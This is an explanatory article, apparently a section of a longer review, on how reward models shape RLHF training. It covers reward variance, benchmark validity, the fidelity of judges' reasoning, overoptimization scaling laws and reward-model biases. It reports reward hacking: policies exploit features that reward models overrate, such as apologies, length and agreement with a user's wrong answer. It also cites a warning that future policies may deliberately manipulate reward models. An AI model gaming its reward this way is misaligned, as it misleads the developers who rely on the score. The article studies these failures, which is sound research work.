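reward variance = E[(r(y) − average score)²] = ½ × E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where E means the average, and y and y′ are two responses that the policy writes independently. The last expression is half the average squared margin between two of the policy's own responses. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and reward variance only on its size.

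Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt, each a third of the time, and two reward models score them.

| Response | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Middling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Worst | −0.5 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.33 | 0.00007 |

The two models rank the responses in the same order, but their variances differ by a factor of about 4,900. Since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, researchers have to put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

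Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the policy wrote the middling response 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, the wide model's variance would fall from 0.33 to 0.01. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses therefore can't measure reward variance.

### Why a narrow spread slows training

Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average for that prompt and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible response, and a larger number means a higher probability. Each training step changes a response's number in proportion to

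(probability of the response) × (its score − the average score).

This is 0.244 for the best response with the wide reward model and 0.0033 with the narrow one. One step of size 1 raises the probability of the best response from 33.3 to 41.8 per cent with the wide model, and to 33.4 per cent with the narrow one. Both models push the policy in the right direction, but the narrow model's push is about 73 times weaker.

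Earlier work had shown that low reward variance makes the gradient (the direction and size of the next update) small. That alone doesn't prove that training is slow, because a small gradient could grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't grow quickly enough to make up for the slow start. For a policy that writes token by token, the time it needs to improve by a given amount is at least a constant times

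(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for improvement in both the reward model's own score and true quality, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes infinitely small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The constant is also very small for long responses, and a maximum length of 512 tokens alone divides the minimum time by about 2 million. The theorem therefore shows how the minimum time depends on variance, but it can't be used to predict how long a real run will take.

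A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if the margins between its scores are small enough. Razin and colleagues compare such a model with one that gives a single excellent response a high score and scores the others near zero, in reverse order of quality. With ten possible responses there are 45 pairs, and the second model correctly ranks only the nine that include the excellent response, an accuracy of 20 per cent. The policy still improves faster with the second model, because the high score quickly makes the excellent response more likely.

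The proof uses the simple policy with one number per response and requires a weak KL penalty. Training time also depends on how often the starting policy writes the excellent response. Any single long text is extremely unlikely, so even the faster training could take very long in practice. The theorem covers almost every combination of accuracies. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't mean that accurate reward models are bad for training.

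The best reward model can also differ from policy to policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to one good response and the same low score to everything else, but the high-scoring response is different for each model. A policy that often writes the first model's high-scoring response and almost never the second's will improve quickly with the first model and slowly with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second response and almost never the first, even if both policies start with the same average quality. The proof also uses the simple policy.

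These results don't apply to best-of-N selection. The wide and narrow models would pick the same response, and Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better at best-of-N than a perfectly accurate one.

### An experiment with small reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained small reward models on AI preference labels. The policy was Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, to relabel the UltraFeedback dataset and to compute the gold reward, a score that stands in for true quality. They trained the reward models on 33,135 UltraFeedback prompts and kept another 8,284 for reinforcement learning.

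Five reward models started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model as the policy. They differed in the share of prompts, from 0 to 100 per cent, for which the training pair came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This "flattened" model still ranks every pair correctly, but it gives all responses to those prompts nearly equal scores.

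| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

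Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs, that share is 31 per cent. The other 69 per cent comes from differences between prompts, which can't help the policy choose a response.

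The trained reward models rank in almost opposite order on off-policy and on-policy accuracy. The model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback's responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Choosing it for its high off-policy accuracy would have been a mistake, because in these experiments, reward models with high off-policy and low on-policy accuracy trained poor policies and tended to cause overoptimization.

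The reinforcement learning used RLOO, which samples two responses to each prompt and rates each by how far its score exceeds the other's. After one epoch of training, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. This fits the theory, in which variance determines how fast the policy raises the reward model's score, and accuracy determines how much of that rise is real improvement.

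In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gold reward had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained models.

### Limits of the experiment

These correlations are based on only six reward models. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation of −0.51.

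The flattened model also strongly affects the correlations for accuracy, because it combines perfect accuracy with slow training by design. Among the other five models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. A stronger test would compare normally trained reward models that have equal accuracy on the policy's responses but different reward variances.

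Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy in four versions. The table gives each property's correlation with the gain in gold reward.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B policy | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| 1B policy | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| 1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
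| 1B, different scaling of scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 1B, policy first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Variance alone predicts the gain much less well in the repeats, while on-policy accuracy correlates positively with the gain in all of them. The combined measure predicts the gain best in every row, but it is weak in the last one, probably because the policy had learned to write like UltraFeedback. The five trained reward models then had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance could do little to distinguish them.

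The correlations also describe the policy after only one epoch of training, when it had seen only half the prompts. The main runs lasted six epochs, and with enough training the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance from the starting policy, so accuracy still protects against overoptimization, even if variance matters more for early progress.

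### Different policies, different reward models

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models for two epochs. The table gives the gain in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the heading. The last three rows are for three of the same policies trained with a different algorithm, GRPO.

| Policy and algorithm | GRM-Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma 2B (65.4) |
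|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, RLOO | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 1B, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3B, RLOO | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 1B Instruct, RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3B Instruct, RLOO | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Pythia 1B, GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
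| Llama 1B, GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama 1B Instruct, GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

With RLOO, three reward models were each best for at least one of the six policies, as the theory predicts. But RewardBench scores predicted the results fairly well, since the highest-scoring model was best for four policies and the lowest-scoring model was worst for four. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as those for Llama 3B Instruct, where results varied by about 0.007 between runs.

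High reward variance isn't enough to train a good policy, as the results for RM-Gemma 2B show. It had the highest reward variance with all six policies, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' responses, so little of that rise was real improvement.

### Does dividing by the spread solve the problem?

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The wide model's scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become 1.28, −0.12 and −1.16. The narrow model's scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The two reward models therefore give the policy training signals of about equal strength. The division should also restore the flattened model's margins, apart from the effect of any small constant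 the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. The theorems concern training without this division, so they don't directly apply to GRPO.

Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models but not with the flattened one. Including it would have been the direct test. The best reward model still seemed to depend on the policy. GRM-Gemma 2B was clearly best for Pythia 1B, and GRM-Llama 3B was slightly ahead for Llama 1B Instruct. For the other Llama policy, the four reward models performed about equally, although Tulu 8B had been clearly ahead with RLOO.

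These runs can't show that variance caused the differences, because Razin and colleagues sampled only two responses per prompt. With two responses, GRPO always produces the same two values, one positive and one negative, whatever the margin between their scores. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the update depends only on which response scores higher. The differences between reward models in these runs must therefore come mainly from how they rank the policy's responses.

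Dividing by the spread probably lets GRPO avoid much of the slowness that low variance causes, but it can also make the training signal noisier. If a reward model scores two responses 0.51 and 0.50, their order may be noise. RLOO gives that pair almost no weight, but GRPO with two responses gives it as much weight as a pair with a margin of 2. This could be a particular problem for small reward models trained on noisy labels, since label errors shrink their margins. Razin and colleagues note that multiplying all scores by a constant also amplifies the noise in the gradient. In their preliminary runs, this kind of scaling didn't change the pattern of results.

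### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its best-of-N results well. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result when the reward model picked one of 16 answers. The factuality section was the best single predictor, and the maths section predicted results in maths and code especially well.

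They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter policy, with PPO, another policy gradient method. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. All the reward models used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as the policy. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy in other ways.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Trained policy |
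|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 50 to 69 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 6 to 42 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 66 to 67 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69 to 73 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, to 54.5, while one that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised it to 60.2. The policies trained with the nine well-matched reward models all scored within 1.2 points of one another, so there was almost no variation for benchmark scores to predict.

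Malik and colleagues published each reward model's scores on several benchmarks, so readers can calculate how well each benchmark predicts the trained policy's performance.

| Measure | Correlation, all 17 reward models | Correlation, without the three poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.78 | −0.72 |
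| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| Best-of-16 result | 0.85 | −0.54 |

Leaving out three deliberately poor reward models turns every correlation negative. These benchmarks can identify a terrible reward model, but they didn't help choose among the other 14. The correlations are negative mostly because the five mismatched reward models scored well on the benchmarks but trained worse policies, so the correlations don't show that accuracy does harm.

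The mismatch doesn't have to be large to matter, since Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues didn't report reward variance for these runs, so we don't know whether the Llama Instruct reward models gave nearly equal scores to Tulu's responses or ranked them badly.

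They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model. That is harder with a small reward model, because a 1-billion-parameter reward model can't start from a 70-billion-parameter policy. The best available substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, but these experiments didn't test that. In Razin and colleagues' RLOO runs, all four Llama policies did best with a reward model built on Llama, although for one of them the differences were small enough to be noise.

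In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that Frick and colleagues compared PPE scores with the performance of policies trained using DPO on a fixed set of data. In that setup, the reward model only picks the better and worse responses, so the spread of its scores doesn't matter, and the policy trains only on responses the reward model has already judged. PPE's results may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score.

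### Is moderate accuracy better?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones, according to scores from separate, highly accurate models for each task. It attributes this to more balanced and stable training, citing how the KL distance changed.

Razin and colleagues' theory suggests another explanation. The moderately accurate reward models may have spread their scores more widely, or been more accurate on the policy's own responses than on the test. In either case, moderate accuracy itself wouldn't be the advantage. Malik and colleagues also found no peak at moderate accuracy among nine well-matched reward models. The models' RewardBench 2 scores spanned almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them were about equally good. These results give developers no reason to make a reward model less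 accurate on purpose.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two equally accurate reward models can also rely on different features of the text. Lai and colleagues studied this with reward models that write out a judgment before choosing between two responses. In one of their examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic response, but gives that response's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with such a reward model may learn to write more bullet points.

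One study compared two open judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than 1 point on each of three benchmarks, and used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward given by the judge rose in both runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

To look for a cause, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of responses and check whether the judge had identified the same decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate, at 74.7 and 74.1 per cent, but RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Their fidelity scores, the share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reason, were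 30.6 per cent for RRM-32B and 44.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

Smaller judges more often reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. On HelpSteer3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the wrong reason for 45 per cent of its correct verdicts, and a version that reasons at length did so for 35 per cent. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode did so for 12 per cent, although its accuracy was only 3 to 4 points higher.

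Across all the judges used for training, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.37, while the fidelity score correlated with it at 0.95. These published coefficients match a set of seven judges that includes RRM-32B. Recalculating them without RRM-32B narrows the gap between the two considerably.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
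|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

So label accuracy does poorly here largely because of one judge. That judge matters, because a developer would want some warning before a policy gets worse. But six or seven judges are too few to show how much better fidelity is in general.

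The training experiments give more direct evidence. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges in two ways, rewarding either every correct verdict or only correct verdicts with the right reason. At 8 billion parameters, rewarding verdicts alone raised the judge's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 with the untrained judge. Rewarding reasons as well gave the judge a similar accuracy, 89.8 per cent, but the policy averaged 59.7. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the policy averaged 59.1 with no judge training, 59.4 with rewards for verdicts alone and 61.7 with rewards for reasons too.

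Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations used to train the judges that were rewarded for their reasons. These judges may therefore have scored high on fidelity partly because they were trained to reason like the model that graded them, though that wouldn't explain why the policies did better on outside tests. A judge's stated reason may also not be what determined its verdict, and some preferences have several valid reasons.

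Most small reward models output only a score, so developers can't calculate a fidelity score for them. Developers can use a test like RM-Bench to check whether a model prefers responses for some wrong reasons, such as length or formatting. But RM-Bench uses a fixed set of responses, and when the three poor reward models were excluded from Malik and colleagues' runs, it predicted the trained policy's performance no better than RewardBench 2 did.

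## What happens when a larger policy is trained against a small reward model?

A policy usually improves at first when it trains against a small reward model, even if the policy is much larger. If training goes on too long, the reward model's score can keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. In the main experiment, responses began to get worse sooner with smaller reward models, but not with a larger policy. The largest policy tested was no bigger than the model whose scores stood in for true quality, so the result is weak evidence about very capable policies.

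### Small reward models with a larger labeller

To detect overoptimization, researchers have to check the quality of a policy's responses repeatedly during training, and paying people to do this would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a gold reward from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early assistant. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They left out two even smaller models, which barely beat guessing. The policy in the main experiments had 1.2 billion parameters.

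The design is close to training on AI preference labels, because small reward models learn the preferences of a larger model. But in this experiment the larger model's labels are correct by definition. With a real AI labeller, a policy could also exploit mistakes that the reward model copied from the labeller, and this experiment can't detect that kind of exploitation.

Gao and colleagues used the reward models both for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty. With both methods, the average gold reward rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers from the policy, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest-scoring one was about a tornado, with a score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.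 Among 30,000, it was about a pothole, with a score of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55, so a single prompt doesn't have to follow the average trend.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL distance between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R for the gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the averages well:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

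reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. A larger a makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner. Best-of-N leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but it still has a KL distance because keeping only the top response changes each response's chance of reaching the user. This distance is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000.

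Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

At the peak the slope is zero. For best-of-N this means

a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b) and R = a²/(4b),

and for reinforcement learning

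a − b ln d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1) and R = b × exp(a/b − 1).

Suppose a is 1 and a slightly better reward model lowers b from 0.5 to 0.4.

| At the peak | b = 0.5 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N: d | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N: KL distance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Best-of-N: number of responses | About 6 | About 12 |
| Best-of-N: gain in gold reward | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning: d | 2.7 | 4.5 |
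| Reinforcement learning: KL distance | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward | 1.36 | 1.79 |

With the better reward model, the developer can usefully draw about twice as many responses for best-of-N, and the largest gain grows by 25 per cent. In reinforcement learning, the policy can move nearly three times as far in KL distance before it starts to get worse, and the largest gain grows by 32 per cent. These invented numbers don't show which method is better, because the real values of a and b differ between the two methods. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much greater KL distance than best-of-N for the same gain, but it reached a higher peak.

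The curves are fairly flat near the top, so going 25 per cent past the best d loses about 6 per cent of the gain in best-of-N and 3 per cent in reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at d = a/b for best-of-N, where the KL distance is four times its value at the peak, and at d = exp(a/b) for reinforcement learning, where it is about seven times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward at any given KL distance was about the same with and without a KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

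### Larger reward models and larger policies

b fell smoothly, by roughly the same amount each time the reward model's size grew by the same factor. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, so a larger reward model improved the policy mainly by making the peak later and higher, and had less effect on early progress. For best-of-N, a also changed smoothly with size.

The number of labels also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust, whatever their sizes. If so, a developer could partly make up for a reward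 model's small size by using more labels.

They then compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against a reward model of 12 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the larger policy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, although the researchers had thought the larger one might overoptimize much sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also almost the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

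This comparison included only two policy sizes, and the larger policy had 6 billion parameters, the same as the gold reward model. If a policy learned to make errors too subtle for a model of that size to detect, the gold reward would not penalize them and the policy would seem to be improving. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for future policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

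### Does the reward model have to be as large as its policy?

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, argue that a reward model should if anything be larger than the policy, because telling better responses from worse ones is hard. They compare the reward model to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from those made by a second network, the generator. They say experience shows that the discriminator should be larger than the generator.

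They didn't test reward models of different sizes, and their results suggest that the training data were a bigger problem than size. They built their reward model from the policy, so the two were the same size, but trained it on responses from other systems, including ChatGPT and Llama. In an early attempt, the reward model agreed with human judges on only 56 per cent of pairs written by the policy. They later measured accuracy on ten types of task, after balancing the training pairs so that the better response was longer in half of them. The table averages the ten results.

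| Source of the test pairs | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Other systems, as in training | 80% | 67% |
| The policy | 66% | 46% |

The reward model did worse than guessing on the policy's own responses when the better response was shorter, even though the two models were the same size.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared reward model sizes directly in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, which included preference pairs and answers marked right or wrong, and used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. These are the results with PPO and four responses per prompt.

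| Test | Before training | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

The policy trained with the larger reward model did better on all four reasoning tests, though not on general knowledge. With 16 responses per prompt, its lead in average score shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. On AlignBench, which tests how well responses suit users' preferences in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference data, a reasonable guess that they didn't test.

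They also trained policies of up to 200 billion parameters. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. The reward model's smaller size can't fully explain this drop, because gains also shrank for larger policies when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, at least as many as any policy. Larger policies start with better scores and have less left to gain, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

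The evidence therefore doesn't support a rule that the reward model must match the policy. The 200-billion-parameter policy still improved with a reward model about a sixth of its size. A larger reward model is often better for a given policy, but the policy's size doesn't seem to set a minimum. (How fast a policy learns also depends on how widely the reward model spreads the scores of that policy's responses, which size alone doesn't determine.)

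### Newer measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats Gao and colleagues' set-up with current models. The 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labels up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, all written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The three small reward models also come from the Qwen3 family. The gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K)),

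where M is the number of labelled pairs and K is the limit on the KL distance.

The K part of the formula limits how much any policy can gain by moving a given distance. If the quality of the starting policy's responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, moving a KL distance of K can raise the average quality by at most σ√(2K). The log M part comes from the labels, because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and the best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization.

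More labels therefore help, but slowly. Going from 3,000 pairs to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6. Ignoring constants, this increases the largest possible gain by about 25 per cent. The useful KL distance grows by 4.6, the logarithm of 100.

The proof assumes that each response's quality is independent of every other's, so a label gives no information about responses outside the labelled pairs. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the main evidence for the formula is its fit to the experiments, where it accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. But those experiments optimise by best-of-N or by reweighting the starting policy's responses, not by reinforcement learning. The reward models also range from about a seventh of the policy's size to the same size as the policy.

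*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. One of its reward models learns to predict an expert model's scores. Updates between training rounds made this reward model agree with the expert again, but in every round the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust. The score-only model may have been so easy to exploit because a single score contains little information about why a response is good.

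Overoptimization doesn't always appear, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on questions with known answers, using a calibrated AI judge to supply the reward. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the judge did not overrate the policy's answers on average. But the run was short, and a policy has fewer ways to earn an undeserved reward when each answer is either right or wrong.

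Developers most need to know what happens when a policy is much stronger than a current compact reward model. No published study seems to have repeated these measurements for that case, using an even stronger gold reward or human experts to judge the results.

### Responses unlike the training pairs

Some of the gap between a reward model's score and true quality would appear even if the policy never wrote anything unusual. Suppose the score is the true quality plus random error. A response can then score highly because it is good or because the error happens to favour it, and picking the top scorer selects for both. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any rise in score is

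(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the reward model's error has half the variance of the true quality, two-thirds of the rise in its score reflects real improvement. The policy keeps improving, though by less than its scores suggest, so this error alone doesn't explain a fall in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mostly because the policy drifts away from the responses in the reward model's training data.

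Suppose answers to some prompt get better as they lengthen to 300 words and worse beyond that. All the training pairs contain answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model is so simple that its score can only be a linear function of length.

| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Line fitted to the first three | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 15.3 |

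The line ranks all the training answers correctly, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards 600 words, where the score is highest and the quality is lowest. More training pairs of 100 to 300 words wouldn't help, because the line already fits that range about as well as a line can.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point mathematically. If a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, training finds the best approximation for the starting policy's responses. That approximation generally stops being the best as soon as the policy changes, even with unlimited training data. A more flexible model could fit the curve in the example, which may partly explain why larger reward models overoptimize later.

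The obvious remedy is to collect new pairs from the current policy and retrain. A line fitted to answers of 300 to 600 words slopes downwards and would push the policy back towards shorter answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

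Retraining therefore adds b × d × ln k, assuming a and b stay the same and the distances add up. Each additional stage helps less than the one before because ln k grows more slowly as k increases.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of retraining. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the new pairs in each round. Overoptimization became weaker from round to round, but most variants gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the pairs from all rounds so far worked much better than the other ways of handling the data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that continually adapting the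 reward model to the policy's latest responses during policy training made PPO faster and gave better results on new prompts than leaving the reward model fixed.

### Features the reward model overrates

A policy can also exploit a reward model without writing anything very unusual. If a feature of the text raises the score without making the response better, reinforcement learning makes that feature more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

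The KL distance needed to exploit such a feature depends on how common the feature already is. If a share f of the starting policy's responses have it, a policy can include it in every response at a KL distance of ln(1/f). The distance is only 0.7 for a feature found in half of all responses, and 4.6 for one found in 1 per cent. A modest KL limit therefore gives little protection against features that are already common.

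In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which were trained on the same preference pairs. The other two are an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older model built on DeBERTa.

The test for length used school maths problems. Each reward model had to score a correct answer higher than an incorrect one of about 180 words. The correct answer was about 170 words long in the first comparison and nearly 480 in the second. To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell. To test for undue agreement with the user, they took questions that the reward model normally got right and had the user suggest a wrong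 answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |

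The DeBERTa model favours long answers, as one would expect of an older reward model. The four newer ones often prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they tried to remove the preference for length. The direction of the bias may also depend on the task and the labels, since Wu found that reward models rely more on length when more of their labels are wrong.

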